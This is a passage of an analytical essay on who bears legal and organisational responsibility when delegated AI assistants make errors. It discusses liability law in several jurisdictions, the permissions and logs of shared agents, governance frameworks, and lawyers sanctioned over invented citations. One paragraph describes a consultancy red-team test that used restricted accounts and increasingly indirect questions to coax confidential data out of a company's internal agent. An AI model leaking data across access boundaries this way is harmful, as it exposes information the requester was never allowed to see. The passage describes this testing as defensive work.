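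False statements are an exception if someone reasonably relied on them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt used the airline's chatbot to plan a trip after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline refused him the discount because its actual policy didn't allow applications after travel.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for itself, and called that "a remarkable submission". Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy. The tribunal replied that a customer has no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

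The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and doesn't bind other courts. It also concerns a customer who hadn't chosen or configured the chatbot. If the manager's company sent a customer a wrong price from an AI-written spreadsheet, the customer could make a similar argument against the company. The company would have more trouble making that argument against Anthropic or OpenAI, because it agreed to check the output when it accepted their terms.

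Under March 2026 guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, a business that uses an AI agent to deal with consumers is responsible for what the agent does, as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. The authority can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. Like the Air Canada decision, the guidance protects the customer and leaves the business and the provider to divide the loss.

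### California's rule on autonomy

Both OpenAI and Anthropic choose California law for their US business contracts. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code has barred people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. The law can apply to individual users too, although Vogel describes it as preventing companies from avoiding liability this way. Neither the provider nor the manager can use Claude's independent choice of the June budget as a defense.

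A defendant can still contest liability under this rule by arguing that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that other people were at fault. The provider could say that the manager skimmed the report, and the manager could say that the provider's software hid the newer file. The rule also doesn't change the liability caps in the provider's contract. It matters most for people outside the contract, such as a contractor who loses money because of a false figure.

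According to Vogel, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want the federal law against hacking to cover those who build or run an AI agent, if it causes damage recklessly. Overwriting one tab would rarely be reckless, but a company might be reckless if it sold an agent it knew was deleting files.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Lawyers long disagreed about whether the previous directive, from 1985, covered software. The new one covers software, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

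It also covers the destruction or corruption of data, so it is relevant to delegated editing. Compensation can include the cost of recovering or restoring files. If the owner can restore everything from a backup for free, she may not have suffered a financial loss. An assistant that emails a salary spreadsheet to the wrong person has leaked data rather than destroyed it, which raises questions of data protection law instead.

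Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a company can't. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses it privately. It excludes physical property only if that property is used exclusively for work. It therefore covers a laptop used for both work and family photos, but not a spreadsheet on that laptop that combines household bills with freelance invoices.

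A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Courts must consider its instructions, its foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after release. According to the directive's preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. If an assistant routinely destroyed files, its provider couldn't defend it merely by pointing to a help page about backups.

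The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when the evidence is on the provider's servers. If she has a plausible case, a court can order the provider to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the provider refuses. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to her, so a $100 cap would have no effect on this claim.

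A directive works through national laws, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass theirs. If a country is late, someone who lives there can't normally sue a private company under the directive. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim might have a claim against the state for its delay. Anyone planning a claim would therefore do well to check their own country's law first.

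The directive's start date raises another problem, because Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work both appeared before December 2026 but their providers update them constantly. The directive's preamble treats a substantially modified product as newly made available when the modification happens. A completely new model seems more likely to count as a substantial modification than a corrected menu, but courts will have to decide which updates qualify.

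### A family archive

In a hypothetical case, a retired teacher connects an assistant to a folder of 4,000 scanned letters and photographs on her computer and types "Remove the duplicates and sort these by year". The assistant mistakes the backs of letters for duplicates and deletes several hundred. She has no backup. An attempt to recover the files would cost $600. Some of the originals are gone, and rescanning the rest would cost $900.

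In Claude Cowork, she would normally see a prompt before a permanent deletion. But Anthropic says this protection doesn't cover computer use, in which Claude operates the applications on her screen. It also may not help if the assistant overwrites a scan instead of deleting it. If she saw a clear prompt and clicked "Allow", her claim would be much weaker under any of these laws.

If she lives in Ohio and pays $20 a month for Claude, Anthropic's terms exclude her loss and cap any remaining liability at $120. With ChatGPT, the cap would be $240, and OpenAI's terms exclude damages for lost data. OpenAI requires arbitration for most disputes but allows individual claims in small claims court, which would be the most realistic place for a $1,500 case. She could argue that the assistant was a defective product, but US courts disagree about whether software is a product.

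If she lives in an EU country that has passed its law implementing the new directive, she can probably claim the full $1,500, as long as the product is new enough and she can show that it was defective. The new directive no longer excludes the first €500 of property damage, as the 1985 directive did. Whether she gets anything for the sentimental value of the letters depends on national law. The court could reduce her compensation because she had no backup, and the provider would certainly mention its advice to keep one.

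The hardest point would be whether the software was defective. The provider could argue that everybody knows AI makes mistakes, so nobody is entitled to expect a perfect assistant. She could reply that people do expect an assistant asked to sort photographs to leave them intact, and that the software could have moved the files to the recycling bin. She would then be objecting mainly to the irreversible deletion, and only incidentally to the mistake about duplicates. That seems the stronger argument, but no court has yet applied the new rules to an AI assistant.

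The directive doesn't apply in the UK, but she might not need it there. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader whose digital content damages a consumer's other digital content must repair the damage or pay for it, if reasonable care and skill would have prevented it. The trader could argue that a cloud assistant is a service rather than digital content, but the Act also requires traders to provide services with reasonable care and skill.

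### A company's budget file

The manager's company has 40 subscriptions at $25 a month, so its cap under Anthropic's business terms would be $12,000. That is more than the $8,000 it lost, but the company would still probably recover little or nothing.

The terms exclude lost profits, anticipated savings and lost data. The company could argue that the colleague's $3,000 of extra work is a direct cost, but Anthropic would call it a consequence of losing data. The company would first have to show that Anthropic broke a promise, but Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and doesn't promise accurate or complete output. The limits also apply to negligence claims. Any dispute would go to private arbitration in San Francisco, or in Dublin for European customers, and the arbitration could easily cost more than the claim.

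OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 gives a customer slightly stronger grounds for a claim, because OpenAI promises that its services will materially match their documentation. If an administrator chose a setting that requires the assistant to ask before every change, and it changed the workbook without asking, the customer could argue that OpenAI broke this promise. The customer couldn't argue this if the assistant only picked the wrong budget, because the agreement makes the customer responsible for checking the output.

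The EU directive wouldn't help, because the claimant is a company and the file is used for work. The manager couldn't claim personally either. If she had used her own Claude Pro subscription for the report, perhaps because the company hadn't bought one, Anthropic's consumer terms would apply. Its liability would be capped at $120, and she would have promised to indemnify it for claims arising from her use. Using a personal account at work can move a risk from the employer's contract to the employee's.

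So the retired teacher might recover everything in one country and $120 or less in another, and the company would bear nearly all of its loss almost anywhere. (Whether it could then recover anything from the manager depends on employment law.)

### Who could prevent the loss most cheaply?

In the 1970s the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could prevent it at the lowest cost. That party then has a financial reason to act whenever prevention costs less than the accident. If bargaining were free, it wouldn't matter much which party the law made liable, because the user could pay the provider to add a safeguard, or the provider could pay the user to be careful. But users don't negotiate the terms of a $20 subscription, so the law's choice matters.

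There is a good case for making users bear the loss, because they know what their files are worth and can decide how much checking they deserve. The manager remembered the August cut and could have typed "use the August revision" in five seconds, while Anthropic would have had to guess. The retired teacher could have copied her archive onto a $60 drive, which would also have protected it from theft and disk failure.

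If the provider paid for every error, careful users would subsidise careless ones. If users lost an average of $10 a month each, a $20 subscription would have to rise to at least $30, even for someone who uses the assistant only for recipes. Users would also have less reason to check anything, and providers could respond by asking for approval constantly, so that they had a record of the user clicking "Allow" before every loss. Those approvals would be weak protection, given that fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command.

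The case for making the provider pay is that a software change protects every task, while a user's precaution protects only one. Suppose that checking for newer versions of a file costs the provider 20 cents per task and lowers the risk of a serious error in an unreviewed report from 6% to 4%. For the budget report, this saves $100 on average. The manager's $45 review saves more, $200, but it prevents only about $4.40 of harm per dollar spent, compared with about $500 for the check.

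Both precautions would probably be worth taking. Even if the review saved only $125 once the software check was in place, its net benefit would still be $45. The law therefore shouldn't make one party bear every loss, because the provider would gain little from adding the check if the manager paid for everything, and the manager would gain little from reviewing the report if the provider did.

At present, liability alone gives the provider very little financial reason to prevent errors. With a $120 cap, it would pay at most 2.4% of a $5,000 loss, and often nothing. The risk of losing customers is a serious incentive when an assistant visibly deletes an inbox, but customers can't leave over errors they haven't noticed. Vogel cites a public record of 59 agent security incidents, which took a median of 70 days to come to light. Wrong numbers in a spreadsheet aren't security incidents, but there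 is no obvious reason to expect people to find them faster.

In prompt-and-reply chat, the user is usually the cheapest preventer of a wrong-file error, since she picks the file and the provider never sees the alternatives. In a delegated task, the provider's software does the searching, and its defaults determine whether the user sees a prompt. The cheapest preventer then depends on what went wrong:

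| Cause of the loss | Cheapest preventer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The request omits a fact that isn't in any file | User | Only she knows it |
| The assistant misses a newer version in the connected folder | Provider | Its software does the searching |
| A summary drops the instruction to leave a tab alone | Provider | The user can't see or control the summary |
| Staff get write access that they don't need | Deployer | Its administrators control the tools |
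| The assistant changes a file without keeping the old version | Provider | Its software could copy the file first |

Some of these cases are harder to decide than they look. The finance team could have archived the June budget in a few seconds, which may be less work than any search improvement. But it would have to keep doing this for every file, while the provider could improve the search once for all its customers. A user who turns off a safeguard after a clear warning should bear more of the loss than one who never changed the default.

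The strongest case for provider liability is the failure to save a copy of a file before overwriting it. The software can already identify the file, and saving the old version first would usually cost a fraction of a cent. Saving a copy wouldn't require any information about the file's value or who maintains which tab. The retired teacher could then restore her letters and the colleague could recover his forecasts, provided they noticed the change while the copies still existed.

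A large business could negotiate terms that follow this division. It might accept the risk of a vague request but ask the provider to pay for restoring files that the assistant changed against a recorded instruction, with a liability cap well above a year's fees. The provider would want proof that the instruction existed, so both sides would need logs of what the assistant read and changed. Consumers can't negotiate such a clause, which is a good reason for the law to give them similar protection, as the EU directive partly does.

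## Who answers for the assistant's work inside an organisation or a profession?

Companies rarely sue their own staff over honest mistakes, and many countries' employment laws make such suits difficult. An employee who answers for a wrong budget usually has to explain it and fix it, and may get a warning or lose a bonus. In the original example, the manager was the obvious person to answer for the budget, because she wrote the request, connected the folder and sent the report. In a larger company, several people might share those tasks.

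Suppose an analyst in the finance team builds a shared budget agent, and 20 department managers start using it. The manager's deputy runs the agent, which uses the June budget again, and hands the report to the manager, who signs it and sends it to the board.

| Person | What they controlled | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The request and the first check | Leaving out facts he knew, or not checking the draft |
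| Manager | Whether the report went to the board | The figures in it, and whether her deputy had time to check them |
| Analyst | The agent's instructions, connections and approval settings | Mistakes the agent would make for anyone who used it |
| Administrator | Which apps and write tools the company allows | Access that the job didn't need |
| Finance team | The two budget files | Leaving the June budget unmarked |

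The manager still owes the board a correct report, whoever prepared it, but disciplining her may not prevent the next error. If one report in 20 uses the wrong budget, the deputy's request is a good place to start looking for the cause. If all 20 do, the cause is probably the agent's instructions or the folder, and issuing 20 separate warnings would not correct it.

### Whose account does a shared agent use?

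OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes agents that one employee builds and others can run, including from Slack. The builder chooses how the agent signs in to each connected app. It can use an end-user account, where each person who runs the agent signs in as themselves, or an agent-owned account, where everyone shares one fixed connection. That shared connection can be the builder's own account or a service account, which doesn't belong to any person.

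The choice determines which files the agent can reach. It also affects whose name appears in the workbook's version history, which normally shows the account that made each edit:

| Account used | What the agent can open | Name likely to appear on an edit |
|---|---|---|
| The deputy's | Files the deputy can open | The deputy |
| The analyst's | Files the analyst can open | The analyst |
| A service account | Files the company has opened to that account | The service account |

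The analyst works in finance, so he can probably open the payroll file. If the agent uses his account, it could reveal colleagues' salaries when the deputy asks why staff costs rose, even though nobody shared the payroll file with the deputy. OpenAI warns administrators that people who use such an agent may be able to see data or take actions "as the creator". If the agent overwrites the contractor tab, the colleague may see the analyst's name on the edit and blame him, though the analyst was on holiday and the deputy made the request.

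OpenAI recommends giving the agent a service account with only the access it needs. This avoids accusing the wrong person, but the name on an edit no longer identifies anyone, so the company needs ChatGPT's logs to find out who asked for the change.

Both questions are easiest to answer when the agent works through an end user's account, but this can cause a different mistake. If the deputy can't open the August revision, the agent working through his account can't either, and it might use the June budget with no sign that a later version exists. Two managers with different access could then get different answers from the same agent.

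According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), these agents can't use end-user accounts in Slack because Slack can't pause a run while each person signs in. The agent relies on a shared connection instead, and its builder can have it respond to every message in a channel. In Slack, the agent keeps one memory per channel, whereas in ChatGPT it keeps a separate one for each user. A figure that one manager mentions in Slack could therefore turn up in another manager's report.

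The builder has some ways to limit the damage. By default, the agent asks before it changes anything in a connected app, although the builder can turn this off. He can also add constraints, such as limiting the agent to reading one Google document. This would have solved the budget problem until the next revision. Constraints apply only to what the agent requests, so if the builder blocks searches for the word "confidential", a search for something else can still return a confidential email.

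A shared agent can also have several editors. Any of them can rewrite the instructions and publish a new version while some of the connected accounts still belong to the original owner. The analyst could end up lending his access to an agent whose instructions he didn't write. Earlier versions remain available, so the company can at least see the previous instructions.

### What should the record contain?

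To work out what happened to the budget report, the company would need the deputy's request, the agent's instructions at the time, and the version of each file the agent read. The company would also need the old and new contents of anything the agent changed, any approvals, and the account the agent used. Current products record much of this, but often only on the more expensive plans or after an administrator has set it up.

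Claude Cowork gives companies two kinds of record. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes the first, a stream of events that Team and Enterprise customers can send to their monitoring software. The events cover each tool Claude used, the folders the user connected, and whether the user approved an action, rejected it, or had allowed it through existing permissions. Events from the same prompt share an identifier, so an investigator can group them.

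By default, though, this stream leaves out the text of the request and the paths of the files Claude opened. The company could see that somebody connected the finance folder, but not that Claude read the June budget. Administrators can add these details for sessions that start in the desktop app, but not for sessions that start on the web or a phone, or for scheduled tasks in the cloud, which people are least likely to be watching. Anthropic tells users to review the results of scheduled tasks after each run.

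The second record is fuller. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes transcripts that include prompts, responses and tool activity, along with a verified user ID. The feature is in beta for Enterprise customers. Some of the record, including transcripts of sessions on employees' own computers, exists only if the company had switched the feature on at the time. In its training material for administrators, Anthropic advises setting this up before staff get access, because nobody can fill the gaps later.

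OpenAI's logs for workspace agents record each run, each call to a connected app, how the agent signed in, and what it read from or wrote to memory. Companies can also retrieve an agent's full configuration and change history. But according to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, these records are available only to Enterprise and Edu customers, even though companies on the cheaper Business plan can also build shared agents. OpenAI keeps the logs for only 30 days. An error in a quarterly report might not come to light until the next quarter, when any log the company hadn't downloaded would be gone.

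| Information | Cowork event stream | Cowork transcripts | OpenAI compliance records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Only if switched on | Yes | Yes |
| Files read | Folders by default, file paths only if switched on | Connector activity | Calls to connected apps |
| Approvals | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Account | User's email address | Verified user ID | How the agent signed in to each app |
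| Copy of the file before the edit | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

For a colleague whose work has been overwritten, the last row is the biggest omission. They would have to rely on the document store's version history, then match its timestamps against the assistant's log to find out who asked for the edit.

Keeping a full record also has drawbacks. It lets compliance staff read what employees typed, including, OpenAI notes, messages from chats an employee has locked with a PIN. Employees who dislike this may switch to personal accounts, which leave the company with no record. A sensible compromise might be to log file names and edits for everyone, but let staff read the text of requests only when something has gone wrong.

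These records are mainly for administrators. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a US legislative proposal that would require certain agents representing users to keep real-time records of their actions and show them to the user. That would help the deputy, but the colleague wasn't the user, so he would still have to ask someone else what had happened to his tab.

### Singapore's framework

In January 2026, Singapore's government published guidance on dividing this work. The ministry MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. The current text is version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, the government agency that regulates media and telecoms. It draws on feedback from more than 60 companies and is guidance rather than law.

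Under the framework, organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. In its example of how to divide the duties, senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and what data they may reach. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents and teach people to use them. Cybersecurity teams set the basic protections and look for weaknesses. Users follow the rules, attend training and report problems.

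PwC Singapore contributed an example that is close to the budget report, in which agents draft research and analysis for internal reports. One person answers for whether the use of the system is appropriate and has enough human oversight. A risk team advises on access and other controls, and a technical team builds the system and manages changes to the underlying model. Specialists check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it. This division seems sensible, since a specialist can judge the analysis but probably wouldn't notice that the model had changed.

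IMDA also wants companies to check that reviewers properly examine what an agent proposes. Companies could track how often reviewers reject or change proposals and how long they take to respond. Few rejections and very short response times may mean that reviewers are approving proposals without checking them, or that the agent is usually right. Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them would therefore be a better test.

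Under the framework, each agent should have its own identity, tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. The record should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular person. As a rule of thumb, people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. The analyst follows this rule by lending his shared agent only his own access, but the deputy can still use the agent to reach the payroll file. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover the people who run the agent as well as the person who sets it up.

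Companies can test for this problem. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, had a consultancy try to extract information from its internal agent. The testers signed in with restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions about information those accounts weren't supposed to access, such as a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. They then compared the answers with the ones authorised accounts received. A company could run the same test on payroll before letting 20 managers use the analyst's agent.

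The framework's example gives document owners no separate role, but another of its case studies shows why they should have one. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that fills in security questionnaires from a client's earlier answers and policy documents. During development, the agent gave wrong answers when it found several versions of a document, some of them expired. To fix this, the company organised the source documents and labelled them with version and expiry date, so that software could exclude outdated ones before they reached the agent. At a financial institution in Hong Kong, the agent cut a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes, but Cyber Sierra doesn't give an error rate, so it's hard to tell how well the labels worked.

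Somebody has to keep such labels correct. The finance team is the natural choice for the budgets because it knows when a revision replaces an earlier file. But this extra work mostly benefits other departments, so the company would have to make it part of somebody's job. The colleague could likewise mark his tab as his own.

### Should every agent have a named owner?

NHIMG, a group that writes about the security of accounts used by software, proposes that every agent have a named business owner and a named technical owner before it can act. They would approve what the agent may do, review its behaviour and deal with exceptions. Elsewhere NHIMG asks for a single accountable person who can explain the agent's current access and decisions. Its example is a finance agent whose owner can suspend it if it starts sending payments to unusual recipients.

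If an assistant has a single owner, the colleague knows whom to call about his forecasts, whereas two owners may each assume the other is dealing with the matter. Singapore's framework is looser, since it lets a company tie an agent to a department or a supervising agent. A supervising agent can't accept the consequences, though a department can at least send somebody to explain.

Ownership also has to outlast the launch. NHIMG says the most common mistake is to treat approval of the launch as ownership, which leaves nobody responsible afterwards. Braintree's *Who answers for the AI agent your team built last week?* (2026) reports that new agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio have had their own sign-in identity since May 2026, but that naming an accountable sponsor is optional. If the builder leaves and the company deletes the account, a shared agent has no owner until an administrator assigns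 one. (Braintree sells consulting on this subject, and its article is an advertisement, though it cites Microsoft's documentation.)

One objection to naming an owner is that the owner may simply be a convenient person to blame, which Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Suppose the company names the analyst as owner of the budget agent on top of his normal job. The 20 managers then start using it for weekly updates as well, which makes 1,040 reports a year. At 45 minutes each, a proper review of them would take him 780 hours, or nearly 20 working weeks. If he doesn't do it and a wrong number reaches the board, he can be blamed because his name is on the form.

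NHIMG partly accepts the objection. It says ownership "is not real governance" if the named person can't influence the agent's access or rules. The analyst also needs time to do the job, permission to switch the agent off even if 20 managers complain, and access to the logs, which often belong to administrators.

A company could also limit what it expects an owner to answer for. The analyst can reasonably answer for the agent's access, instructions and testing, and for acting on reports of errors. He can't know whether the marketing department's contractor costs look right, so the person who uses each report should answer for whether its figures look right. He could feasibly check one weekly update in 20, which would take him 39 hours a year and should reveal a mistake that affects everyone, such as the one in the June budget.

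Before automating a task, Dayos, another company in the Singapore framework, considers whether a person could realistically review each step, how bad an error would be, and whether anyone could reverse it. Its agent resolves routine IT requests like password resets by itself, needs an engineer's approval for harder ones, and isn't allowed to change security settings or permissions. If a company can't find an owner with enough time and authority for an agent, it should probably give the agent less to do.

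### When a professional signs

Professions have long held the person who signs a piece of work responsible for it, whoever or whatever prepared it. The best-known AI example is the 2023 New York case *Mata v. Avianca*. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer, used ChatGPT for research on a passenger's claim against an airline. He wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing, which cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. LoDuca hadn't read any of them. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but said lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

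LoDuca was in a similar position to the manager whose deputy ran the agent. He trusted a colleague and may not have known that AI was involved, but he was accountable to the court because he had signed the filing.

Other courts have also penalised lawyers who didn't use the AI themselves. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, though only one of them had used ChatGPT. She didn't penalise their firm, because she thought it had made reasonable efforts to prevent this. The same year, the High Court in London referred a solicitor to his regulator for relying on his client's research, in which 18 of the 45 cited cases didn't exist. The judges also said the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to prevent such errors.

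It seems right to treat a firm with sensible rules better than one with none. But a firm could issue a policy requiring its lawyers to check everything, give them no time to do so, and cite the policy when something goes wrong. Courts and regulators would have to ask whether the policy was workable, just as the company should ask whether the analyst's ownership was workable.

The American Bar Association advised in Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, that lawyers who manage a firm should set clear policies on generative AI, and that supervisors should make reasonable efforts to ensure that staff follow them and get training. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers also need the client's informed consent before they put confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and a standard paragraph in the engagement letter isn't enough.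 The opinion is advisory, and state bars and courts set the binding rules.

Shared agents make confidentiality harder to maintain. Law firms often keep some clients' files from lawyers who act for other clients. If a shared drafting agent uses a senior partner's account, a junior lawyer could ask for a typical settlement figure and receive one from a client whose files she isn't allowed to see. Using the account of the lawyer making the request would be much safer, provided the firm had set each lawyer's access correctly.

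In auditing, UK standards make the engagement partner, who leads the audit, responsible for its overall quality. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates UK auditors, published guidance on AI in June 2025, including how to document its use. It also reviewed the six largest audit firms and found that they weren't formally monitoring how automated tools affected the quality of their audits. A partner at one of these firms is therefore responsible for an audit's quality without good evidence of whether the tools improve it.

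Audit files must let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand what the team did and why. Under international standards, firms normally keep them for at least five years. An audit team that used a workspace agent would need to save the relevant parts of the agent's work, because OpenAI's 30-day log would disappear long before anybody inspected the file.

Consultants have no comparable licence to lose, but their clients can ask for a refund. In 2025 Deloitte wrote a report for the Australian government on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that didn't exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee and issued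 a corrected version that disclosed the use of GPT-4o. The department that commissioned the report said the findings and recommendations hadn't changed. Deloitte answered for the work as a firm, but neither its own review nor the department's had caught the errors.

All these cases involve sources that didn't exist. It is unclear whether any court or regulator has disciplined a professional over an assistant that had access to a client's files. Microsoft seems to expect that people might use Cowork for legal filings without human review, since it gives them as an example of work that Cowork shouldn't do without it.

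Mistakes with client files may also be harder to catch than invented case citations. An opposing lawyer can look up a cited case and discover that it doesn't exist. But if an assistant quotes a clause from last year's draft of a contract, a lawyer who checks only the wording will find the clause in the client's folder and may not notice that the draft is out of date.
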